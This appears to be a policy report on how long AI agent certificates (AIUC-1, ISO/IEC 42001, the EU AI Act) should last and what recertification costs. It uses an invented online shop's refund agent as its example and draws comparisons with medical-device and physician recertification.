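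Finally, the shop records what it changed and when, who approved it, and the results of every test, including the failed ones. If the shop could leave out failed tests, it could repeat a test until the model passed by chance. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 22% chance of completing at least one of five runs of 300 attempts without a failure. For plans with several changes, Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) reports that FDA recommends a table showing which parts of the protocol apply to each change. The certifier should receive the record and add the new model version to the certificate, so buyers can see that the certificate covers the agent now in use.

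### Small changes that add up

A company can apply a sensible rule to each change, never see a reason to retest, and still end up with a very different agent. If each of 20 minor edits has a 2% chance of making the certified claim false, and the chances are independent, there is a 33% chance that at least one has done so.

A badly designed change plan can make this worse. Suppose it lets each new version score up to one percentage point below the previous version. After ten updates, the agent could score ten points below the version the certifier approved, even though every update passed. The plan should therefore compare each version with the certified one, or use a fixed pass mark.

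Schnurr recommends that routine updates normally not count as substantial modifications, but suggests a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to one. The project behind the paper had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, and companies that frequently update AI systems would benefit from the leniency toward routine updates. The periodic check is a reasonable way to limit that leniency, although Schnurr notes that it would add to the cost of compliance. For the shop, the certifier could compare the current agent with the original after every 20 edits or every three months, whichever came first.

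### Changes that nobody reports

These rules work only if someone notices the change. Hsu and colleagues imagine a bank whose supplier releases a new model version. In their example, the release matches an entry on the profile's list, which suspends the profile, and the bank's governance committee sees this the same day. This would work well for announced releases, but an unannounced change would match nothing on the list.

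Schnurr finds that the AI Act largely doesn't address how companies in a supply chain should tell each other about modifications. The Act does require the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. Those agreements would be a natural place to require notice of changes, though a small company may struggle to get a large model provider to agree to this.

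Burugupalli and colleagues recommend a register of every outside model, tool and data source that an agent depends on, with each entry giving a named owner, an incident procedure and a fallback. The refund agent's register would list the model provider, the company behind the order system and the payment company. It would show who should read each supplier's notices, but the shop would still need its own tests to catch changes that suppliers don't announce.

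Monitoring is the obvious remedy, but it is difficult. Hsu and colleagues cite NIST AI 800-4, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, on the difficulty of detecting drift, keeping logs across several systems and monitoring AI systems live. In the case of the refund agent, a rise in refunds might mean that it is approving refunds it should refuse, or that a supplier has shipped a faulty batch of shoes. To find out, the shop may have to combine its own log with records held by the payment company and the model provider. And since the agent pays refunds within seconds, an overnight check will find a problem only after the money has gone.

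Shared platforms make changes easier to see but increase their effect. Some banks let staff build many agents on one internal platform, and BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are doing so. Hsu and colleagues would give such a platform its own profile, and the profiles of its agents would rely on it. A material change to the platform would void all the agents' profiles at once. To avoid suspending agents unnecessarily, the platform's owner would need an accurate record of which agents use which components.

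The behavior of the people around the agent can also change. Under the shop's certificate, an employee must approve every refund above the limit. If the employee gets used to the agent being right and starts approving everything within two seconds, the shop still literally meets this requirement, but the check has lost most of its value. Hsu and colleagues would base an agent's level of autonomy on how people actually review its work, whatever its settings require. They suggest measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. They would also occasionally insert a harmless but wrong proposal, blocked from taking effect, to see whether the reviewer catches it.

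## How long do certificates for AI systems last today?

Under existing schemes, certificates for AI systems last between twelve months and five years, and most schemes require checks during that time. In the table below, the two AI Act rows apply only where an outside body has assessed the system. UL 3115 is a scheme from the testing company UL for products with built-in AI. Its details are less certain than the rest because they come from a secondhand account by AI CERTs, a company that sells AI qualifications.

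| Scheme | What it covers | Longest validity | Checks in between | What prompts an early review | After a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An agent, within a stated scope | 12 months | Technical tests at least every 3 months | The holder lists the changes that need its own approval and testing | A new certificate needs a new assessment |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | 3 years | An audit at least once a calendar year | Complaints or major changes | The certifier can restore it within 6 months |
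| UL 3115 | A product containing AI | 3 years | Annual visits | Product changes or failures to meet the rules | The maker must remove the mark on withdrawal |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | A system for a listed sensitive use | 4 years | Audits of the provider's quality system | Changes that could affect compliance or purpose | An extension needs a reassessment |
| EU AI Act, Annex I | AI in a product that has its own EU safety law | 5 years | Set by the product's own law | Substantial modification | An extension needs a reassessment |

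The scheme for agents has the shortest validity period, which is sensible, but providers retire models so quickly that many agents would need a new model before a twelve-month certificate expired.

### Three years for an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates follow the three-year cycle in ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015), the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Auditors return in the first and second years, then carry out a full recertification audit before the third year ends. The first return visit must come within twelve months of certification, but after that auditors only have to visit once per calendar year. A company certified in December 2026 could in principle have its visits in January 2027 and December 2028, almost two years apart.

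Over three years, the shop might replace the refund agent's model several times, and the auditors don't have to test any of the new versions. Three years is defensible for a claim about an organisation's procedures, which usually change slowly, but would be far too long for a claim about what the agent does when a customer lies to it.

The certifier can also visit at short notice after a complaint or a major change. It must suspend the certificate if the holder seriously or persistently fails the requirements or refuses the scheduled audits. A holder that misses its renewal date has six months to finish the outstanding work and have the certificate restored. After that, the certifier must repeat at least the main stage of the original audit.

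NABCB is India's accreditation body for certifiers. Its *F 456 Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) turns ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors, into a list of questions. A certifier must have a legally enforceable agreement with each client, covering every site within the certificate's scope. The certifier must itself keep the authority to renew, suspend or restore the certificate. An accreditation body checks the certifier, which in turn checks the client.

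UL 3115 has a similar schedule but covers a product. According to AI CERTs, UL can suspend a certificate without notice if the product changes or fails to meet the requirements, and it can update its criteria as standards develop. Its rules on changes should be stricter than 42001's, as they are, because a product can change within hours.

### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

AIUC-1 is the scheme in the table that best fits the refund agent. Its July 2026 release, which AIUC attached to its consultation response, contains 51 requirements in force, ranging from data policies to plans for handling failures. Six require outside testing at least every three months. The tests cover resistance to attack, harmful replies, replies outside the agent's job, invented facts, misuse of tools and any other risks specific to the customer. Which requirements apply depends on the agent.

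Schellman (2026), the first audit firm to join the scheme, describes thousands of attack scenarios drawn from real incidents. Sensiba (2026), another of the scheme's auditors, says the audit firm separately reviews the live agent's code, settings and logs. Fin says the whole process takes roughly four to ten weeks, so some of the evidence may be two months old when the certificate's twelve months begin.

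The standard divides its controls into things a holder "should" do and things it "may" do. Holders should limit transactions made through tools, and they may require human approval of sensitive actions. AIUC's own refund example treats human approval as an optional supplement. The refund agent's certified claim depends on an employee approving anything above €200, so a buyer would need to check the full report for that control rather than rely on the badge on the shop's website.

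Between tests, the holder decides how to treat changes. It has to write down which ones need formal approval, name a person accountable for each and test them internally before release. The standard's examples include a new model, material edits to the agent's main instructions, adding or removing safeguards, and a change of 10% in test performance. The 10% threshold is generous, because an agent that decides 98% of refunds correctly could drop to 89% without reaching it, even though its errors would rise from 2 in 100 to 11 in 100.

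AIUC gives financial institutions a much longer list. It recommends reassessing an agent after changes to its tools, credentials, transaction limits, memory or customer population, and after a serious incident or a change in the threats it faces. If a change takes the agent outside its approved limits, the institution should revisit its original decision before expanding the agent's use. This is good advice, and a buyer should ask how closely the vendor's own list matches it. For instance, the shop's new payment tool would clearly call for reassessment under AIUC's list for financial institutions, but under the standard's list it would do so only if it counted as a change to the workflow or to another material part of the system.

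AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so a certificate near its expiry date may rest on a version that has since been revised three or four times. Some revisions matter little to a buyer, such as the one in early 2026 that merged two requirements into others. But a revision could add an attack that the certified agent has never faced. Fin sensibly tells buyers to check which version the assessor used.

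### If the agent fails a quarterly test

Testing every three months seems to be the scheme's main advantage over an annual audit, but how much it helps depends on what AIUC and the certificate holder do when the agent fails a test.

Fin says the quarterly tests are necessary to keep the certificate valid, which suggests that a holder can't skip one. The controls on quarterly testing call for a record of the results, the repairs and how long they took. For attacks, they also call for a named owner and a deadline based on the severity of the problem. They set no pass mark and don't mention suspension, so on their own they would allow a vendor to do badly on a test, open a repair ticket and stay certified. AIUC has separate rules for recertification, so a buyer should ask AIUC what happens to the certificate after a failed test and how many days the vendor has to repair the fault.

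The deadline for repairs matters a great deal. In the simple model of decay used earlier, a certificate was invalid 14% of the time with quarterly checks and 42% with yearly checks, assuming faults were repaired immediately. If each fault found by a quarterly check instead stays in place until the next check, the certificate is invalid 31% of the time, and most of the benefit of checking quarterly rather than yearly is lost.

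Customers may not hear about a bad quarterly retest either. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and he advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest. A vendor that did well has good reason to share that evidence, so a refusal would be some evidence of a bad result.

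### One company in several roles

Zeltser has two objections that also apply to older security audits. The first is that the vendor chooses the scope. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which of its agents to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. A shop could certify a harmless agent that recommends shoes and advertise the badge next to its refund agent.

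The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says companies with several agents typically certify the riskiest first, meaning those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. This is somewhat reassuring, but it describes a habit rather than a requirement, and the Alliance isn't neutral because it helped to develop AIUC-1. A buyer can check the certificate's scope to see which agents it covers.

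The vendor also picks its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already hurt the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used audit of how service companies protect data. The problem should be smaller in AIUC-1 because AIUC runs the technical tests itself, but a lenient auditor could still approve a thin policy document. Zeltser warns that paperwork alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and on harm to society, and the standard's text supports this in places. The two requirements on misuse for cyberattacks and for weapons of mass destruction ask the holder to "implement or document" safeguards.

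His most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents that hold them. It also accredits the auditors. Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026, then audited the customer-service company Cresta while AIUC observed. Observing an audit is a reasonable way to judge an auditor, but no organization outside AIUC has the accrediting role that NABCB has for certifiers under 42001.

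Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that there is a conflict of interest at every step of this chain. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it, and the ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason not to certify bad agents, because AIUC would lose money if an agent it had certified and insured failed.

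The reply is somewhat persuasive, since rating agencies didn't have to pay when a bond they had rated highly defaulted. But AIUC's incentive to refuse a doubtful agent depends on the numbers. Suppose passing the agent brings AIUC €30,000 in fees and premiums and adds a 2% chance of a €1 million claim. The expected loss is €20,000, so AIUC would still gain by passing it. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is €50,000, and AIUC would do better to refuse. AIUC has no such incentive for certified agents it doesn't insure, and a weaker one if other insurers carry part of the risk.

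An insurer with money at stake can still be incompetent. Several specialist insurers that guaranteed mortgage bonds before 2008 collapsed because they had badly misjudged the risk. AIUC could likewise want to find weak agents but use tests that miss them. It warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests overlook one kind of refund fraud, that fraud may work against many certified agents at once.

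Zeltser doesn't discuss a further overlap in AIUC's roles. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team works with the applicant to find and fix gaps before AIUC tests the agent and decides on the certificate. The rules for management-system certifiers forbid them to consult for the companies they certify. Pointing out a gap is a normal part of an audit, but a certifier that helps design the repair comes closer to assessing its own work. Whether AIUC's work amounts to consulting depends on how much help it gives.

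The certificate still has some value. Zeltser would treat the report as useful evidence that someone tested the agent's controls, and would also look for a 42001 certificate to cover the management around the agent. That seems about right. The conflicts are a reason to read the test results and the scope, and to give the badge little weight.

### The accountants join

In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a partnership with AIUC. The result combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, which the AICPA governs (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The two bodies describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

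The SOC 2 half is a report with no formal expiry date. It describes a company's controls on one day or over a past period, often of six to twelve months, and customers usually want a new report each year. The AIUC-1 half is a certificate valid for twelve months from issue. A buyer who receives both should note the last day the SOC 2 report covers and the date of the latest AIUC test, because they may be months apart.

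The partnership gives AIUC-1 the support of an established profession with its own rules on independence. It doesn't obviously answer Korman's objection, because two weeks after the announcement Sensiba was still describing AIUC as the body that accredits the auditors and runs the technical tests. SOC 2 also brings the problem of hurried audits that Zeltser worries about.

### Up to five years under the AI Act

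Under Article 44 of the EU AI Act, a notified body's certificate can last up to five years for systems under Annex I and up to four years for those under Annex III. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts, while Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring. The provider can ask for extensions of up to the same length, but the notified body has to reassess the system before each one.

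These are upper limits, and a notified body may choose a shorter period. The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the certificate hasn't expired. The five-year limit therefore matters most for a system that its provider leaves unchanged while its users, attackers and tests change.

Article 44 is clearer than AIUC-1's testing controls about what happens after a system fails. If a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give its reasons, and the provider can appeal.

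Most Annex III systems will never have such a certificate, though, because their providers assess them without a notified body. The main exception is biometrics, such as face recognition. Providers of biometric systems can do their own assessment only if they have fully applied the EU's recognised standards or specifications. Otherwise they need an outside assessment, and the four-year limit applies.

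A company that sells a hiring agent instead signs a declaration that its system complies. The declaration has no expiry date. The company must keep it up to date, monitor the system in use and reassess it after a substantial modification, but no outsider has to check it after four years. This is odd, because the case for an expiry date is stronger when a company judges its own product than when an outsider does. The Act's defenders could answer that the provider stays legally responsible throughout, and that repeating a self-assessment on a fixed schedule might add little except paperwork. Still, a buyer who hears that a hiring tool "complies with the AI Act" should ask when anyone last tested it.

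The May 2026 deal, part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for Annex III, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for Annex I. A biometric system that receives a four-year certificate when the Annex III rules take effect could keep it until December 2031.

### Review dates without certificates

The companies that build the most advanced models also have review schedules. These reviews don't produce certificates, and they focus on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, much more than on routine matters such as refunds. They are still useful for comparison because their intervals are mostly shorter than those in the table.

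In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages such risks, Anthropic committed in February 2026 to publishing a report on them every three to six months. A developer that reports this often is likely to cover each model more than once before retiring it, whereas a four-year certificate would not come up for renewal in that time.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the parts of the AI Act that cover such models. It asks developers to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They must also assess their overall safety framework at least once a year.

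One exception to the six-month rule is for a model that hasn't changed since the last report, which reflects the view that only changes to the system matter. The code separately requires an update when the developer has reason to think its earlier justification no longer holds, which covers unchanged models that turn out to be more dangerous than their testers believed. An unchanged model therefore has no fixed deadline for an update, and the developer has to recognize when one is needed.

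California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They must publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

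None of these reviews can replace a test of the shop's refund agent, but they could help the shop's certifier decide when to test it. A new report on the model might describe a weakness that fraudsters could use, such as a new way to hide instructions in a complaint. The certifier could then test for that weakness immediately, without waiting for the certificate to expire.

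## What does recertification cost?

To renew the refund agent's certificate, the shop pays the certifier and also pays to run the model through the tests. Its staff spend time collecting logs and answering questions. If the shop delays an improvement until the certifier has tested it, the shop loses whatever the improvement would have earned or saved in the meantime. The shop may also have to wait for a tester if many other certificates fall due in the same month.

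The best-documented figures for a whole industry come from medical devices in the EU, where the European Commission has estimated the cost of renewals to support its argument for fewer renewals.

### What medical-device makers pay

Makers of all but the simplest medical devices need a certificate from a notified body, which lasts at most five years. The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025) gives middle estimates for the main checks, based on surveys of notified bodies and manufacturers and on input from experts. The table shows the estimates for companies with medium-risk devices, for which the notified body reads only a sample of the technical files.

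| Check | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance audit, each year between renewals | €13,750 | €85,000 |
| Sampling of product files, every year | €36,000 (one file) | €216,000 (six files) |
| Renewal audit, every fifth year | €50,000 | €75,000 |

The renewal audit costs about €20,000 for a firm with fewer than ten employees and €100,000 for a very large one. Oddly, a large firm's yearly audit costs more than its renewal audit, which ought to be more thorough. The two figures probably come from different respondents, and both are rough.

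Over five years, these checks cost the small firm about €285,000 and the large one about €1.5 million. The renewal audit makes up 18% of the small firm's total and 5% of the large firm's. Most of the money pays for checks that would continue even if certificates never expired.

Makers of the riskiest devices also need a certificate for the product itself. The Commission assumes that reassessing the product file at renewal costs 75% of the original assessment, or about €56,000 for a typical device. A notified body charges about €17,500 to review a change to a company's quality system and €52,500 to review a change to a product file. The Commission assumes two product-file changes per certificate each year, which would cost €525,000 over five years, more than nine times the cost of the reassessment. The refund agent is likely to change more often than a pacemaker, so the shop should worry more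 about the cost of changes than the cost of renewal.

### Peaks of work

The Commission mainly objects to the timing of renewals. It calls the system "one-size-fits-all" because a company with a clean record faces the same yearly audits and five-year renewals as one with a bad record. Renewals also create peaks of work for manufacturers and notified bodies, and the staff who handle them are unavailable for new certifications. Reviewing old devices that haven't changed may therefore delay the certification of new ones.

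The Commission's figures imply nearly 20,000 quality-system certificates. If their expiry dates were spread evenly, notified bodies would renew about 3,900 a year. If half fell due in the same year, they would have to renew 9,800 in that year, and no notified body could sensibly hire enough auditors for it and keep them on for the next four.

The EU extended the deadlines for moving older medical devices to its current rules after bottlenecks at notified bodies raised fears of shortages. High-risk devices now have until December 2027 and medium-risk ones until December 2028. If many companies get five-year certificates shortly before these deadlines, those certificates will expire in bunches around the end of 2032 and the end of 2033.

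### The proposal to drop the five-year limit

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to remove the general time limit. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* summarises the new arrangement. Notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews according to risk, and they could still suspend or withdraw a certificate. They could also set an end date where they had good grounds, and would have to print it on the certificate. (Great Britain keeps its own five-year maximum, though its regulator is considering a similar change.)

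The European Commission expects this to save €227 million a year. According to the calculations in its annex, about €131 million of that comes from sampling fewer product files in the renewal year, €65 million from reassessing files in less depth, and only about €30 million from no longer reissuing certificates. Most of the saving therefore comes from checking less, which a regulator could do without changing the expiry date.

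The Commission estimates that pre-agreed change plans would save more than twice as much, about €478 million a year (range €246 million to €709 million). This assumes that the plans would cut the cost of reviewing changes by 30%, an industry figure.

The same Commission proposal would also reduce the checks between renewals. Companies with a good record could have a surveillance audit every two years instead of every year. Notified bodies would sample product files and make unannounced visits only when they had a reason. This weakens the argument for dropping the expiry date, because the date matters less only when other checks are frequent enough to catch changes.

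To check according to risk, notified bodies also need to know which devices are riskier. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that a trade group has asked the authorities to give notified bodies access to Eudamed, the EU's medical-device database, for this purpose. A reviewer who can't see a device's incident reports has little basis for deciding that the device needs less attention.

### What the savings leave out

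The Commission says its estimates are probably too low because they mostly count notified bodies' fees and leave out manufacturers' own staff time. Another reason to think the €227 million saving is too low is that its calculation uses the lowest of three estimates of the current cost for file sampling at renewal, but the middle one for sampling in other years. Using the middle estimate for both would give a saving of about €342 million.

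The more serious omission is that none of the calculations includes the cost of faults that a full renewal would find and a lighter review would miss, which makes the savings look too large. The Commission argues that standards would stay the same and that notified bodies could concentrate on riskier cases. That may be right, but it is an expectation, and the savings table does not account for the possibility that it is wrong.

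The Commission's figures imply about 144,000 reports of serious incidents with medical devices in 2024. For a rough calculation, suppose lighter renewals raised that number by 1%, or about 1,440 reports. If the additional incidents did an average of €158,000 of harm each, they would offset the entire €227 million saving. Some serious incidents do much more harm than that and many do much less, so lighter renewals could produce a net benefit or a net loss.

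Manufacturers, who would gain from the reform, supplied part of the evidence on what the present rules cost them. Notified bodies know their own fees but can only guess how many companies would qualify for lighter checks. The figures are good enough to show which costs are large, but not to determine whether the reform is worthwhile.

### Where the reform stands

The European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December and can then begin talks with the member states' governments in the Council. The UK government expected the EU to adopt the law in the second quarter of 2027. Until then, the five-year limit remains in force.

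The committee wants certain device updates to no longer require a complete new assessment. It also wants notified bodies to rely more on earlier audits instead of asking for new documents, and it supports removing requirements that the AI Act and the medical-device rules both impose on devices containing AI.

The lead member's draft of July 2026 would have kept an expiry date on certificates for some devices. Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?* explains that, where appropriate, the first certificate for a breakthrough, orphan or niche device would last five years. The maker could renew it after completing the follow-up studies that the notified body had required. These devices are new or have few patients, so there is little evidence at first certification, and an expiry date ensures that someone reviews the evidence that comes later.

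### What an AI audit costs

Nearly all published prices for ISO/IEC 42001 audits come from companies that sell compliance software or advice. Vanta's *Preparing for ISO 42001 certification* gives $7,000 to $20,000 for an initial audit, and CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost* gives $5,000 to $25,000. ISMS.online puts the two audit stages at £5,000 to £21,000 combined. The consultancy Elevate Consult reports much higher prices from well-known certifiers, with $20,000 to $40,000 at Schellman and about $25,000 to $50,000 at BSI and DNV.

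The highest of these figures is ten times the lowest. Company size explains some of the difference. Some may also arise because companies selling software have reason to make the audit look affordable. A company should ask several certifiers for quotes.

CertPro estimates that each surveillance audit after the first year costs $3,000 to $12,000. On its figures, the audit fees for a three-year certificate total $11,000 to $49,000. That is low compared with the medical-device figures, but it doesn't cover any testing of the refund agent.

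Prices for AIUC-1 are much harder to find. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises vendors on whether to seek the certificate but doesn't mention a price. AIUC-1's quarterly technical tests probably make it more expensive than a review of documents.

ISMS.online estimates that audit fees make up 30% to 40% of the total cost of ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so a company that pays its certifier £10,000 would spend another £15,000 to £23,000 on preparation. CertBetter's *ISO 42001 Cost Breakdown by Line Item*, from another consultancy, puts staff time alone at $15,000 to $30,000 for a mid-sized organisation. That looks high, because its own list of hours adds up to between 70 and 140 with one person in each role and five department managers, which implies a rate of over $200 an hour. The estimate makes more sense if several people fill some of the roles.

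Much of this is work for a first certificate. At renewal, the company already has its policies and mainly needs to collect new evidence. The Commission's medical device figures don't show how much less that costs, because they leave out staff time. Fees in another field give a hint of how much less the certifier might charge. The FIDO Alliance certifies login technology such as security keys, and its *User Authentication Certification Fees* lists member fees of $6,000 for a full certification and $1,200 for a "delta" certification of a changed product. Checking only the change costs a fifth of the full fee, although the fee doesn't cover the developer's own work.

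### What the test runs cost

Running the tests is fairly cheap for an agent that answers customers. In 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project that runs agents on public tests, made 21,730 test runs with nine models for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. Prices and models have changed since, so that figure indicates only the order of magnitude. At €2 a conversation, the 473 staged frauds in the change plan described earlier would cost the shop about €950.

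Reading the results could easily cost more. At five minutes each, the 473 conversations would take a tester 39 hours. The certifier can avoid most of this work for the refund agent, because a program can compare each payment with the order records and pass only the doubtful cases to a person. An agent that gives advice has no such records to check against, so a person has to judge whether the advice was good.

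The cost of testing rises steeply with the strength of the claim. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 test cases without an error, which would cost €6,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 and would cost €600,000. Most shops would not pay €600,000 to protect refunds of at most €200, so their certificates will have to contain weaker claims or be based on control code that a certifier can check by reading it.

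Tests for dangerous abilities cost much more. At an assumed €5 per million tokens, one hacking attempt that uses AISI's upper limit of 100 million tokens could cost €500, and twenty attempts at the same task could cost €10,000.

### Waiting for an auditor

Other estimates for an AIUC-1 assessment are close to Fin's four to ten weeks. The Cloud Security Alliance gives four to eight weeks, and *What is AIUC-1*, by the consultancy CompliancePoint, gives five to ten for companies that already have AI governance in place. ISO/IEC 42001 certification takes longer. Auditors first review documents, then check how the system works in practice, usually four to twelve weeks later according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. A consultant's website, iso42001consultant.pages.dev, estimates that the whole process, including preparation, takes four to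 six months for a small organisation and up to two years for a large one.

These times matter because a provider such as Anthropic may retire a model with 60 days' notice. A business that began a ten-week assessment on the day of the notice would still have no certificate for its new model when the old one stopped working.

All of this assumes that an auditor is available. According to CertBetter's *How Much Does ISO 42001 Certification Cost Compared to ISO 27001?*, auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 are scarce and most certification bodies are still training theirs. CertBetter expects an audit day to cost 15% to 25% more than one for ISO 27001, the older information security standard, for another year or two. This is a consultancy's impression, but plausible for a new standard. AIUC-1 is newer and probably has even fewer auditors.

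A shortage of testers does the most harm when many clients need a test at once, which can happen with AI agents even if their certificates expire on different days. Suppose a certifier has 240 clients and ten teams, each of which tests one agent every two weeks. The teams can do 260 tests a year, which is enough if the work arrives evenly. Then a provider gives 60 days' notice that it will retire a model that 120 of the clients use, and all 120 need a new test. Even if the teams drop all other work, they will have finished only 40 of those tests by the deadline, and the last client will wait until about three and a half months after the model is retired.

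Agents from different companies can share a model that its supplier can withdraw from all of them in two months. Medical-device makers don't usually share a component in this way. Spreading out the expiry dates would therefore solve only part of the problem for agents. Certifiers would also need tests they can run on many agents at once, or change plans that let clients switch models without full revalidation.

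### Reasons to put off a change

When retesting is expensive, certification can discourage changes that would make an agent safer. Suppose fraudsters find a new trick that costs the shop €1,500 a month. A change to the agent's instructions would stop it, but the certifier requires a full revalidation for €30,000, and the certificate has eight months left. Waiting for the renewal would cost the shop €12,000 in fraud, so it would save money by leaving the fault unfixed until then. If the certifier accepted a targeted retest for €6,000, fixing the fault immediately would be cheaper.

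The incentive to wait is stronger when somebody else suffers the harm. If the trick revealed customers' addresses, the shop might lose very little money, and even €6,000 could be enough to make it delay the fix. A certifier can avoid this by letting holders make urgent security fixes immediately and testing them afterwards, with a note on the certificate in the meantime.

AI certificates are too new to show how often recertification delays or prevents improvements. AIUC-1, for example, launched only in 2025. The closest evidence is a warning by Brecker and colleagues about systems being kept from learning to avoid reassessment. In medical devices, the European Commission expects patients to get improved devices sooner once makers can use change plans. This implies that reviews delay some improvements now, but the Commission doesn't estimate how many or for how long. At €52,500 a review, a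 maker with four small improvements also has a reason to wait and submit them together.

A company that can't recover the cost of a certificate from a product with few buyers may respond more drastically and stop selling it. This would fit the Commission's report that the high costs and long certification times under the current rules have contributed to a fall in the availability of devices, though some of that fall may have other causes. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a business that stops seeking certification and runs the agent without it, which most businesses can legally do.

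Staying on an old model has less predictable effects. In the office tests by Styles and Miller, a business that kept GPT-5 to avoid a retest would have missed the improvement in GPT-5.5, but it would also have avoided the three worse models in between. An expensive retest delays good and bad upgrades alike, so a cheap test that could tell them apart would be more useful than either rushing to upgrade or waiting. Businesses can't wait indefinitely, because providers eventually switch old models off.

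Holders can also save money by narrowing what they certify. CertBetter's *ISO 42001 Cost* describes a manufacturer in Perth that certified only the AI system it uses to predict when machines need maintenance, for an audit fee of $18,000, presumably in Australian dollars. CertBetter says a narrow scope is cheaper but gives the company less to advertise. This is a single example from a consultant, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. A narrow scope can be legitimate, since a company with a small budget does well to spend it on its riskiest system.

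### A budget for the refund agent

The figures below are assumptions for the invented shop, chosen to be plausible for a full revalidation. Two testers try to defraud the agent for two weeks, as they did the first time, and the certifier then reads the code and writes the report.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staged fraud by testers | 20 days at €1,000 | €20,000 |
| Code review and report | 3 days at €1,000 | €3,000 |
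| Automated test conversations | 1,500 at €2 | €3,000 |
| Shop's staff time | 80 hours at €50 | €4,000 |
| **Full revalidation** | | **€30,000** |

The day rate affects the cost most. The European Commission's figures for unannounced medical-device audits imply a rate of about €7,200 per auditor per day before travel, which presumably includes preparation and the report. At that rate, the certifier's 23 days alone would cost about €165,000. A cost of €30,000 would be realistic only if AI testers charged much less than notified bodies, although they could also save days by automating more of the work on fraud.

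Suppose that in one year the shop has one full revalidation at €30,000, three smaller automated tests at €2,000 each and two changes of model. If, under a change plan, each model change needs only a targeted retest at a fifth of the full price, as in FIDO's fees, the year costs €48,000. If each change needs a full revalidation, it costs €96,000.

Neither total includes the cost of delay. If a new model would prevent €1,000 of wrong refunds a month and the retest delays it by six weeks, the shop loses about €1,400 more.

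The agent handles 12,000 complaints a year. If it saves ten minutes of an employee's time on each, at €30 an hour, it saves the shop €60,000 a year. Certification would cost four-fifths of that with the change plan, and more than all of it without the plan. A shop ten times the size would save €600,000 and pay roughly the same for its certificate. Small shops would probably do better to buy a certified agent from a vendor that can spread the cost over many customers, and pay separately only for a check of their own tools and refund limit.

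## What happened in other fields that set, shortened or dropped expiry dates?

To measure directly whether expiry dates make AI agents safer, researchers would have to compare failures over several years among many similar agents, some with certificates that expire and some with certificates that don't. Agent certificates are too new for that. AIUC-1 launched in 2025, so its oldest twelve-month certificates have come up for renewal at most once. Other fields have used expiry dates for decades, and some have changed their rules in ways that let researchers compare people or machines with and without expiry dates. None of these fields certifies anything quite like the refund agent, so the reasons a date helped or didn't also matter.

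### Doctors whose certificates never expire

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies internists, who are general doctors for adults. In 1990 it stopped issuing lifetime certificates and began requiring newly certified doctors to renew every ten years. Doctors who already had lifetime certificates could keep them. As a result, doctors certified only two years apart could face different rules, regardless of their ability.

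*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement and ambulatory care-sensitive hospitalizations* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2014) used this split to compare 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to renew in 2001, with 974 certified in 1989, who did not have to. Their patients were on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65. The researchers counted hospital stays that better outpatient care might have prevented.

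Before the renewal year, patients of the doctors who would have to renew had 37.9 such stays per 1,000 a year, and patients of the other doctors had 37.0. Afterwards the rates were 61.8 and 61.4. Both groups' patients were getting older, which may explain much of the rise. After adjustment, the two increases differed by 0.1 stays per 1,000, with a plausible range from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more for the doctors who had to renew. The requirement probably prevented less than 3% of these stays, if it prevented any.

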